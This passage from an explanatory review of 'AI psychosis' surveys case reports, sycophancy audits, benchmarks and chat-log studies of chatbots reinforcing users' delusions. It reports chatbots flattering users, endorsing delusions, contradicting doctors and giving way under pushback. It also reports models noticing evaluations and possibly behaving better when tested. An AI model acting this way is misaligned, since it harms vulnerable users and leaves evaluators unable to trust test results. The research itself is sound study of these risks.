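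Other cases come from the press. Antena 3's *Când chatbotul devine periculos* recounts the case of Dennis Biesma, an IT consultant in Amsterdam who had never had a mental illness when he started using ChatGPT in late 2024. Within months he had put €100,000 into a business based on his belief that the chatbot was becoming conscious. He was hospitalized three times and attempted suicide. Allan Brooks also says he had no history of mental health problems, according to KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026).

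Torous advises caution with such reports because they may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or other medical details. Having no history of psychosis is also weaker evidence of resilience than it seems, since this is true of everyone before their first episode.

If defenders of this view count anyone who becomes delusional as vulnerable for that reason alone, no case could prove them wrong. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure vulnerability first, for example through family history and earlier symptoms, and then follow both vulnerable and resilient people as they use chatbots.

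Even if every victim were vulnerable, the chatbot could still be a cause of the harm. Someone who dies of a peanut allergy would have lived if they hadn't eaten peanuts. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose mania was due to drugs. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions, and it contradicted medical advice. A chatbot that contradicts a patient's doctors can make an illness longer or more dangerous, even if it didn't cause the illness.

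### Whether delusion grows out of ordinary use

Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, argues that the cases in the news are extreme examples of something that happens to ordinary users. She starts from distributed cognition, the idea that people do some of their thinking with the help of tools and other people, as when someone uses a shopping list to remember what to buy. Unlike a list, which stays as written, a chatbot elaborates on what people tell it. For example, a man might mention to a chatbot that his sister has always resented him. When he asks for help with Christmas plans weeks later, the chatbot, which remembers past conversations, might take her resentment as fact and suggest ways to manage it.

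Osler says people can "hallucinate with AI" in this way even if the chatbot never introduces an error. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* describes how she applies this to Jaswant Singh Chail, who plotted to kill Queen Elizabeth II. When he told his chatbot companion that he was an assassin, it replied, "I'm impressed." Osler thinks his case differs in degree from that of the man with the sister, and that a search engine or a frank friend would have been more likely to show either of them another view.

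Her argument is philosophical and doesn't estimate how many people are affected. The same process can also affect people differently. In Chandra and colleagues' model, for example, the extra risk from a truthful but flattering chatbot fell mainly on users who already had a strong suspicion. A similar pattern in real life could mean that most heavy users' beliefs barely change while a few users' beliefs change a lot.

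Marc Augustin, a German psychiatrist, and his colleagues offer a more specific account, the "amplification spiral", which Dupré (2026) describes in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*. A chatbot mirrors the user's way of speaking. Mirroring builds trust between people, and it may also build trust between a person and a chatbot. The chatbot also avoids contradicting the user and closely tailors its replies to what they have already told it. Augustin thinks sycophancy alone can't explain why chatbots tell people that they are unique and that their ideas have great implications.

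If this is right, cutting flattery would help less than companies hope, because a chatbot that no longer praises a theory can still explain it in the user's own words and connect it to her life. The risk should also grow with use, since personalisation builds up over long conversations. The hypothesis is plausible but rests largely on case reports and studies of chatbot behaviour. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that this kind of evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

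In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and fabrications. A sleepless, isolated person might come to no harm if the chatbot disagreed with him, and a well-rested person with sensible friends might come to little harm even from a sycophantic one. If so, both sides could be partly right, because the harm would fall mostly on vulnerable people but its extent would still depend on how companies design their chatbots.

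### Beliefs that clinics don't count

A woman who blames her amalgam fillings for her tiredness could be wrong without being delusional in the clinical sense. Psychiatrists consider how firmly someone holds a belief, whether people around them share it, and whether it fits with other symptoms. Plenty of healthy people believe amalgam is poisoning them. She might go to work, look after her children and spend thousands on having her fillings removed without ever seeing a psychiatrist.

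She would not appear in the Vanderbilt study, which kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. She also should not be part of OpenAI's 0.07%, unless the system flagged her by mistake. Brooks might also be missing from the hospital's figures, because his therapist did not consider him psychotic.

The line between psychosis and ordinary false belief is not always clear. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, reviewed 20 press reports of so-called AI psychosis. He told reporters that there is so far no evidence linking chatbots to psychotic symptoms other than delusions, such as hallucinations or disorganised thinking. He therefore prefers the term "AI-associated delusions", according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*. Someone with a single false belief and no other symptoms may have more in common with a person who fell for a bad argument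 than with a typical patient with schizophrenia. But press reports could miss disorganised thinking, because journalists are not trained to notice it, and the woman at UCSF did jump from one idea to another.

Only Anthropic's estimate might include the woman with the fillings, because it counts conversations in which Claude confirms a self-diagnosis without caveats. It would not measure whether she believed Claude, or whether she was just as certain before she asked.

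## Do today's chatbots endorse fringe claims? Tests by users and researchers

Researchers can audit an old chatbot and a new one by presenting each with the theory of the woman who blames her fillings, then comparing how readily they agree.

### How an audit works

In the summer of 2025, the independent researcher Sam Paech released Spiral-Bench, which tests chatbots in simulated conversations. Another language model, Kimi K2, plays the user, a trusting "seeker" who is drawn to unusual ideas. Each conversation starts from one of 30 prepared openings and lasts 20 turns, each made up of one message and one reply. GPT-5 then marks every instance of nine behaviours in the chatbot's replies, such as pushing back, praising the user or treating a delusional premise as true.

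The Decoder reported that in the early results, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 points, while a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4.

Scores also depend on the character of the simulated user. *AI Induced Psychosis* (Hua, 2025), an investigation posted on LessWrong, tested chatbots on simulated users with signs of psychosis. Claude 4 Sonnet did quite well with them but poorly on Spiral-Bench. Hua concluded that Claude was susceptible to Spiral-Bench's seeker but not to his own characters. Perhaps a chatbot can recognise someone who is plainly ill but miss the danger in a curious person with a pet theory. If so, Spiral-Bench is the better guide to how it would treat the woman with the fillings.

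But the seeker is also an unusual user. Kimi K2, which plays the seeker, is instructed to let itself be led into delusional thinking but not to start it, whereas Eugene Torres raised the simulation idea himself.

### The consumer app and the programming interface

Most audits, including Spiral-Bench, test chatbots through their programming interface (API), which lets software send messages automatically. The public uses an app or website, where the company may add standing instructions and safety filters, or pass sensitive conversations to a different model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences matter. Most of the team work at Princeton University, and Paech is a co-author.

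They took 14 openings from Spiral-Bench. Five concerned conspiracies, such as secretive vaccine contracts and weather control, five suggested mania or psychosis, and four were open-ended, including one about the brain's magnetic fields. Starting from each opening, they had Kimi K2 exchange messages with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both in the app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the app conversations, research assistants copied the messages between the two chatbots by hand.

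Two assistants and GPT-5 scored every reply for four harmful and four protective behaviours. They rated each instance from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong) and added up the ratings, so a reply with one mild compliment and one strong one scored 4 for sycophancy. The table shows the assistants' average scores per turn.

| Behaviour | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, app | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
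| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

OpenAI offers API versions of ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 specifically so that people can evaluate ChatGPT's behaviour. ChatGPT-4o, however, behaved much worse through the API than in the app. ChatGPT-5 seemed to behave slightly better through the API, though the difference in harmful behaviour is well within the margin of error. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to an API score to estimate how the app behaves.

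In the app, ChatGPT-5 added far less to the user's delusions than the older model did, with a harmful score less than a third as high. Sycophancy fell by only about half, and the small rise in pushback could be due to chance.

Kirgis and colleagues write that ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. This somewhat overstates the result, because the scoring counts a strong instance three times. ChatGPT-5's score of 0.78 could mean one moderately flattering remark every two or three turns.

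In the app, the two models reinforced delusions to a similar extent for the first few turns and diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation, so a five-turn test would have missed most of the difference. ChatGPT-4o recommended outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while ChatGPT-5 recommended it increasingly often until near the end. One assistant noted that ChatGPT-4o calmed the user down at first but, after about turn 7, "started to escalate rapidly". In a conversation about vaccines, ChatGPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, followed by a fake official denial.

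The topic mattered as well. In the app, ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour outweighed its protective behaviour in all five conspiracy conversations, but the reverse was true in three of the five about mania or psychosis. ChatGPT-5 treated these two topics more alike, but its behaviour was closer to ChatGPT-4o's in conversations of open-ended intellectual exploration. This fits Hua's experience with Claude, though there were too few conversations to be sure. It may be worrying for people like Allan Brooks, whose conversation began with a question about pi.

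A chatbot can score as protective without showing good judgement. One simulated user told ChatGPT-5 it was calling a crisis line, then riding in an ambulance, and finally in hospital, while continuing to type. ChatGPT-5 responded positively throughout.

The two assistants' scores often disagreed, with a correlation of 0.41 across all behaviours and only 0.21 for sycophancy (1 would mean perfect agreement). Each assistant's scores agreed more with GPT-5's than with the other's. The main comparisons held regardless of which of the three did the scoring, so they are more trustworthy than the exact numbers. This also reduces the concern that GPT-5 was lenient towards a model so similar to itself.

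An audit can also go out of date quickly. In Spiral-Bench's August 2025 results for the same 14 openings, the API version of ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. By early October, the ratio had roughly reversed when GPT-5 did the scoring. The model's name hadn't changed, but OpenAI says that name points to whatever GPT-5 model ChatGPT currently uses, so the company had probably replaced or adjusted the model behind it.

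### Replaying real conversations to newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real transcripts rather than simulated users. The transcripts came from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots, and the researchers cut them into excerpts of up to 20 messages. They gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and asked for the next reply. Later tests used the original transcript, without the model's new replies. GPT-5.1 judged whether the replies showed any of 16 behaviours.

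This is a larger and more careful version of what the New York Times reporters did with the Brooks transcript. The table gives the share of tests in which the reply showed each behaviour. The delusional category includes endorsing a delusion, and the sycophantic category includes telling the user that an idea has grand significance.

| Source of the replies | Delusional | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
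| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | about 21% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 37.6% |

Every model did better than the chatbot in the original transcripts, as expected, because Moore and colleagues had deliberately picked excerpts in which that chatbot behaved badly. It is fairer to compare GPT-4o's new replies with GPT-5.4's, which showed less than a third as much behaviour that reinforced delusions. Sycophancy fell by much less, only back to about the level of GPT-4 Turbo, an older model that was less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

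Other companies' models show no such clear trend. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's xAI, gave delusional replies in about 70% of tests, the highest rate of any model tested. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason before answering made no clear difference. In its written reasoning, a Qwen model often justified its replies as role-play or creative writing.

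Adding 100 earlier messages to a conversation raised the chatbot's rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for how often it had already behaved that way. The extra messages had no detectable effect on sycophancy. A model could therefore look safer in a 20-message test than it would after a week of use.

The replays are partly unfair to the models, because each model continues a conversation that another chatbot has already steered into delusion. They don't test whether the model would have objected on the first night. On the other hand, the tests left out the memory features that let some apps carry a theory from one conversation to the next. Also, 18 people can't represent all users. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

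The judge, GPT-5.1, is another source of error, since its labels matched human labels 77.9% of the time. The researchers set its thresholds to avoid false alarms, which usually means missing some real cases, so the true rates may be higher. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score does not show that a model is clinically safe.

### Giving way under pressure

In a simpler kind of test, researchers ask a question with a known answer and then dispute the chatbot's reply. *FIGS* (2026) explains that the challenges in SycEval, a 2025 benchmark of maths and medical questions, come in four strengths. The mildest is a plain contradiction, and the stronger ones add a claim of expertise, then a justification and finally a made-up citation. GPT-4o judges whether the chatbot's answer has changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

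*PARROT* (2025) found that chatbots changed their answers in about 58% of cases. Most of these changes were from wrong to right, so chatbots must have switched from right to wrong in fewer than 29% of cases. Correcting a mistake when a user objects is often what a chatbot should do.

Even when a chatbot changes a wrong answer to the right one, it may be doing so for a bad reason. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a version of SycEval in which a language model invents evidence for the challenge, whether it is pushing the chatbot towards a wrong answer or the right one. A chatbot that gives in to a fake citation and happens to end up correct might give in just as easily to a false claim about mercury. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha also measures whether a chatbot accepts correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones, to separate stubbornness from good judgement.

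These tests still miss a great deal. *FIGS* points out that SycEval passes a correct answer even if the chatbot adds unwarranted praise. Many harmful requests also have no answer that can be marked right or wrong. Suppose the woman asks how to find a dentist who removes amalgam safely. A chatbot could give her accurate advice without questioning whether her fillings are making her tired.

*No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues that scores chatbots separately on whether they uncritically adopt the user's framing, validate the user's feelings and avoid giving clear guidance. The framing score is the most relevant to fringe beliefs.

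A chatbot can resist one kind of sycophancy and be prone to another. *Syco-bench* tests whether a model takes the user's side in an argument, shifts its position to match the user's, prefers ideas the user claims as their own, and plays along with delusional statements. *PARROT* reports correlations below 0.3 between these tests, so a model's score on one explains less than 9% of the variation in its score on another. The MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes an "AI Nutrition Label" that summarises such results for the public. A single sycophancy grade on such a label could hide a weakness that matters to a particular user.

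### Training a chatbot to be warm

Some of these faults may come from making chatbots friendlier. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions the same questions.

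The warm models made more mistakes on every set of questions. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, while the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. (The paper's summary speaks of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.)

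The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user also stated a wrong belief, and was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, even without stating a belief. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's wrong belief. A warm model may therefore be especially likely to agree with someone who is tired, miserable and convinced that her fillings are to blame.

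To check whether any fine-tuning would have raised error rates as much, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so warmth is the more likely cause, although the two styles may differ in other ways. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

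The warm models mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. A company that relied on those tests would probably not notice the problem. But the models date from 2024, and companies use more elaborate training than the study did. The finding is strong evidence that warmth can reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence that it does so in current chatbots.

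Warmth may also make the extra errors more convincing. Suppose a neutral chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and people accept half of its errors, or 10 false answers per 100 questions. If warmth raised the error rate to 27.4% and doubled the odds of acceptance, roughly as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people would accept 67% of the errors, or about 18 false answers per 100 questions.

### The companies' own figures

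When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. OpenAI chose the prompts and decided what counted as sycophantic, so neither figure is a rate for everyday use. The Princeton audit also found a drop, with sycophancy in the app roughly halving.

Anthropic also reports progress. *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2025) says that in the company's automated audits, its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions.

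The 2026 figures are less dramatic. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) summarises that model's system card, the safety report a company publishes with a new model. Anthropic used its open-source audit tool, Petri, which scores behaviour from 1 to 10 by frequency and severity. Opus 4.7 scored about the same on sycophancy as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and noticeably better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Yet Anthropic's expert testers reported that it was prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", a weakness that a persistent user with a theory would exploit.

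Anthropic reports that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in the later Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Sycophancy scores alone would not show this problem, since a chatbot that disagreed with everyone could score zero.

Commentators have questioned how much such figures prove. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. A judge from the same family as the tested model may share its biases and rate a gushing reply as normal. The Princeton team could rule out a serious problem of this kind only because people had scored the same replies.

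Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's responses mentioned that it might be in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models' responses did. Zvi Mowshowitz notes a similar increase for Claude Opus 4.8 in his article of that name, although Petri's data showed the opposite and Anthropic seemed confident that Petri was wrong. If a newer model is both less sycophantic in tests and better at recognising them, the scores alone can't show how much of the improvement reaches users. Using real transcripts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Moore and colleagues replaced the names in theirs with fictional ones, some with professional titles that look out of place in a casual chat and could reveal the test.

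### Checks that one person can run

Users and researchers commonly suggest a few checks to someone who thinks a chatbot has helped them make a discovery: start a fresh session, state the opposite view, try a second model, and ask for the strongest objection.

The woman with the fillings could test whether her own opinion changes the chatbot's answer by opening two new conversations with its memory switched off. In both, she would describe her age, her eight fillings and her six months of tiredness in identical words. She would then add "I'm convinced the fillings are causing it" to one and "I'm convinced the fillings have nothing to do with it" to the other, and ask in both how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the fillings are the cause.

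Suppose the chatbot answers 55 to the believer and 10 to the sceptic. The medical facts were the same, so the 45-point gap comes from her stated opinion or from chance, since a chatbot often gives different answers when asked the same question again. She can tell which by repeating each version a few times. If the believer gets 50, 55 and 60 and the sceptic gets 5, 10 and 15, her opinion is changing the chatbot's answers. *Syco-bench* measures much the same thing across many questions.

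She now knows not to trust the 55, but she doesn't know whether 10 is right, because the chatbot may have been flattering the sceptic. Averaging two flattering answers wouldn't necessarily give her the right one either.

The check also misses any error that doesn't depend on her opinion. If the chatbot cites the same invented Swedish trial in both conversations and answers 70 each time, the gap is zero and she may feel reassured. The same happens if she leaves something important out of both descriptions, such as how badly she sleeps. Because she runs the check on the first message, it can't show how the chatbot will answer after 200 messages about mercury.

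A fresh session removes the pressure of the earlier conversation if the app doesn't remember it. But if a user pastes in the old chatbot's polished summary of her theory, she brings much of the slant with it. The same is true when she tries a second model. Gemini rejected Brooks's discovery only when it was given the story from the beginning. Two models can also share a mistake, because companies train them on much of the same text.

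Asking a chatbot for the strongest objection is the most direct remedy for selective truth, because it can bring out facts the chatbot left out. But a chatbot can produce an objection to almost anything, including a correct theory, so she still has to judge whether the objection is fatal. Someone with a theory of physics may be no better able to judge the objection than the theory. It would help to take the objection to a person who knows the subject, or to ask what measurement would settle it. For the fillings, a first step could be a blood test for iron and thyroid problems, since the results don't depend on how she words the question.

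## Who starts and who sustains a false belief? Evidence from real chat logs

To see how a real person responds to what a chatbot writes, researchers need logs of real conversations, which record both sides. Audits and replayed transcripts cannot show those responses.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a Stanford-led team (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations.

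### Nineteen people and their logs

From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers ran a survey in which volunteers could upload their conversations. More logs came through the Human Line Project, the support group, and journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, that their software could not easily read, or that showed no evidence of delusion. Because of that last criterion, all 19 logs contain delusions.

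The smallest log has 125 messages and the largest has 121,415, almost a third of the total. Half the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, but one has 5,067. Among messages from chats with a known model, 81% came from chats with GPT-4o and 12% from chats with GPT-5.

Nine of the logs involved a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine involved discussions of whether the chatbot was sentient. One participant died by suicide. In a companion study, *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about such experiences. Many of the 19 were interviewed, and their accounts matched their logs.

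Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes, each a yes-or-no question about a single message, such as whether the chatbot claims to have feelings or whether the user states a belief that is impossible or extremely implausible. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. The researchers counted a score of at least 7 as a yes, or at least 9 for some codes.

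They then checked 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code, half picked at random and half from those Gemini had flagged. Three people judged each message without seeing Gemini's answer. Gemini's answer matched the majority's 77.9% of the time. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect, agreement was 0.57 between Gemini and the human majority and 0.61 among the human judges.

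Gemini mostly erred by flagging too many messages. It flagged 116 that the human majority did not, and missed only 8 that the majority did flag. Its labels were among the least reliable for chatbot messages that gave the user or his ideas grand significance. People agreed with only 4 of the 13 it flagged, so the study's figure of 37.5% for this behaviour is probably much too high. Gemini did better on ordinary praise and encouragement, where people agreed in 15 of 18 cases.

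### Why the published percentages differ

Some press accounts put the share of delusional messages at over 15%, and others at nearly half. Both figures come from the study, but they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|
| User messages that state a delusional belief | 15.5% |
| Chatbot messages that endorse a delusional belief | 29.4% |
| Chatbot messages that claim or imply sentience | 21.2% |
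| All messages with any kind of delusional content | more than 45% |
| Chatbot messages that praise or encourage the user | 65.0% |
| Chatbot messages with any kind of sycophancy | more than 70% |

These are averages across participants, so the person with 121,415 messages counts the same as the person with 125. The paper's introduction puts sycophancy at more than 80%, but its chart and the researchers' online summary give the lower figure.

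The 45% covers eight codes, including one for metaphysical themes such as souls or astrology. The first two rows are better measures of false belief, because someone can mention souls without believing anything that experts would reject on the evidence. But the codes in those rows are narrow, because they exclude false beliefs that are commonly held. They would probably miss the woman who blames her fillings, as would the clinical figures.

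The sycophancy figures are also hard to interpret, because the code for praise includes simple reassurance and remarks like "Great idea", which a chatbot might offer anyone. Without logs from unharmed users, nobody can tell whether 65% is unusual.

After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same stage. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot claimed sentience or told the user that his ideas had grand significance. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may tend to prompt them.

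### Who raised the idea first

Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), the university's own account of the research, describes a typical sequence in which a person presents an unusual or grandiose idea and the chatbot affirms it. The study's short summaries of individual logs are more varied.

One user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, based on the chatbot's erroneous explanation of physics, and decided to notify space agencies. This case roughly fits the view that made-up facts are the main problem. Another user asked for mind-blowing insights about mind and reality, and the chatbot responded with increasingly ungrounded physics, including a "Stillness Wave Theory" that the two then developed together. A third gave the chatbot a lot of text about AI consciousness. A fourth began by using the chatbot to write fiction and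 ended up believing the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

It is hard to say who started the belief in some of these cases. A person who asks a chatbot to blow his mind has not proposed a theory, but he has asked for something more exciting than accurate physics may offer. Moore and colleagues do not count who first stated the false belief in each log, and they note that logs often omit part of a user's history with chatbots. There is better evidence about what happened after a delusional idea entered the conversation.

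### Four paths of influence

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, first posted in April 2026, Mehta, Moore and colleagues reanalysed the logs of the same 19 people. They used only the labels showing whether each message endorsed a delusion, and distinguished four ways one endorsement could lead to another.

In a hypothetical chat, a man tells a chatbot that his radio is picking up tomorrow's news, and the chatbot replies that he has discovered a "temporal echo". The user has influenced the chatbot. He writes back that the echo must be how he knew his sister was about to phone, so the chatbot has now influenced him. He then asks how to label the axes of a chart, and the chatbot calls the chart "the first map of the echo". Nothing in his question called for this, but the chatbot's earlier replies are still part of the conversation and it has stayed consistent with them, so it has influenced itself.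 Finally, after several messages about spreadsheet software, the man brings up tomorrow's news again unprompted, which is his influence on himself.

The statistical model treats each delusional message as a push. It raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, and the effect then fades. If another push comes before the last one has faded, the two add up. For each path, the researchers estimated how strong a push is (β) and how quickly it fades (λ). After k turns, a single push multiplies the odds of a delusional message by

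e^(β × e^(−λk)).

The table applies this formula to their estimates for a typical participant. A turn is a message from the side being influenced, and a value of 1 means no effect.

| Path | Odds multiplied by, at the next turn | At the third turn | At the fifth turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 3.5 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.7 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Chatbot on itself | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
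| User on self | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

With no earlier delusional messages, the chatbot had about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion in its next reply. One delusional message from the user raised this to about 21%. A delusional message from the chatbot raised the user's chance of sending one from about 5% to 8%.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that people have strong but short-lived effects on chatbots, and that chatbots' effects on people last longer. However, both effects had almost vanished by the fifth turn, and only each side's influence on itself persisted.

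The chatbot's influence on itself was also the largest when added up over whole conversations. On average, its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion, while each of the other three paths raised the odds by between a quarter and a half. The researchers compare the chatbot to a flywheel, a heavy wheel that keeps turning after the initial push. The finding fits the Brooks case, in which the chatbot that rejected the discovery had no earlier confirmations to stay consistent with.

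In the table, however, users and chatbots seem to let go of ideas at about the same rate. A single push lost half its strength in about 2.5 turns in chatbots and 2.4 in users. The chatbots' total was much larger mainly because they produced more pushes, endorsing delusions in 28.6% of their messages compared with 15.3% of users' messages.

The researchers also tested whether chatbots echo their users without affecting them. They removed the path from chatbot to user and refitted the model, which then predicted users' messages significantly worse. So a chatbot's delusional messages help predict what the user will write next, even after accounting for what the user has already written.

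### Prediction and cause

Economists call this kind of relationship Granger causality, but it can exist even when neither thing causes the other. A falling barometer, for example, helps predict rain but doesn't cause it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and in their summary they describe the results only as "consistent with feedback loops".

Something outside the log could lead both the user and the chatbot to write delusional messages. A man entering a manic episode, for example, may hint at his ideas before he states them. Suppose he writes that his radio has been acting strangely, as if it knew things. The coding software might not count this as a delusion. If the chatbot then says that the signal comes from the future, and he agrees, the chatbot's delusional message comes first in the data, although he was already heading towards the idea. The chatbot may still have turned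 a vague feeling into a definite claim, but the model can't separate the chatbot's contribution from his.

Differences between conversations could also distort the results, because the model has a separate baseline for each person but not for each conversation. Suppose someone has 50 conversations about recipes and one about faster-than-light travel. In that one, 60% of each side's messages are delusional, in random order. A delusional message would then predict more of them simply because it identifies the conversation as the one about faster-than-light travel. This could exaggerate all four paths, perhaps especially the lasting influence of each side on itself.

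The model also treats the labels as correct, although in the check people agreed with Gemini's label on only 8 of the 12 user messages it had flagged as delusional. A label describes a message, which may not match what the person thinks. For example, someone may write less about a theory because he has become certain of it and moved on to planning what to do.

Finally, the analysis covers what happened after chatbots endorsed delusions, but not what happened after they objected. The debunking experiments suggest that objections can work, at least in short conversations with study volunteers. Nobody has shown from these logs whether an objection ten days into a delusional spiral would have slowed it.

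### An experiment with simulated users

Researchers can't ethically encourage delusions in real people for weeks, but they can vary what a chatbot says to a simulated person. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, March 2026) did this with characters based on real Reddit users. One group came from 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. The comparison group came from people who posted about things like cooking, engineering and home repairs, and never in the mental health forums.

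GPT-5-nano played each person, using five of their old posts as a guide to their style and concerns. The simulated users talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 or a small Llama or Qwen model. A classifier gave each message a "DelusionScore" from 0 to 1, based on how closely its language resembled posts from the first set of forums.

In conversations with GPT-5, the score rose by about 0.02 per turn for the first group and fell by about 0.01 for the comparison group. The other two models produced almost the same pattern. The increase was steepest when the conversation turned to whether reality is fake or simulated.

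The researchers then gave the chatbot the user's latest score before each reply. Its answers became more cautious, and the first group's scores now fell by about 0.02 per turn with GPT-5. This result is the most useful for judging influence, because the simulated users were the same and only the information given to the chatbot changed. It is also encouraging, because a company could add such a signal without retraining its model.

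But the "user" was also a language model. If chatbots tend to stay consistent with their own earlier messages, GPT-5-nano may have kept building on its own words where a person would not. The score is also a doubtful measure of false belief. Many people who feel unreal know that it is only a feeling, but they would still use the language the classifier was trained to recognise. Shimgekar and colleagues call the conversations stress tests and make no clinical claims.

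### What unharmed users could add

The 19 logs come from people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them, or from their families. Users who still believe in their discoveries are probably missing, as they are from the press cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this gap in 185 written reports to the Human Line Project, whose chief executive is a co-author. The share of reports that described a loss of insight was 38 percentage points higher among relatives, partners and friends than among users who wrote about themselves.

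Flattery also appears less consistently in those reports than in the logs. Of the 102 reports that clearly described delusions, 50 mentioned that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. That may be an undercount, because people described events in their own words and could have left this out.

The period also matters because most messages in the Stanford logs came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since removed from ChatGPT. In the reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025, when GPT-4o was widely used. Only one of the 19 people is known to have used mainly GPT-5. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 still showed sycophancy and delusional content, but did not have enough data to compare the two models.

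The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison group. Researchers could match each harmed user with several unharmed people of similar age and psychiatric history who used the same model about as much and for similar purposes, then code all the logs the same way. Suppose chatbots praised the harmed users in 65% of messages and the unharmed users in 63%. Praise would then be about equally common in both groups and could not by itself explain why only some people were harmed. If the figure for unharmed users were 30%, the evidence that flattery contributes to harm would be much stronger.

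Such a comparison could also show what usually happens when someone mentions a strange idea. If the chatbot objected when talking to unharmed users but agreed with harmed ones, that would point towards the chatbot's behaviour as the explanation. If it agreed with both groups and most people lost interest anyway, differences between people would be the more likely explanation.

If researchers matched Brooks with someone who chatted as much as he did during his spiral, they might pick another person who was already in trouble. They would do better to match people on how much they chatted before the first delusional message.

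Matching also controls only for what researchers can measure. Shimgekar and colleagues matched their two groups of Reddit users on how much they posted and how they wrote, which cut the average difference between the groups from 0.30 to 0.10 standard deviations. They could not match on sleep, drug use or family history, because Reddit posts don't reliably record these. Chat logs don't either, so researchers would have to ask users about them.

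## Does sustained use change what people believe? Surveys and trials

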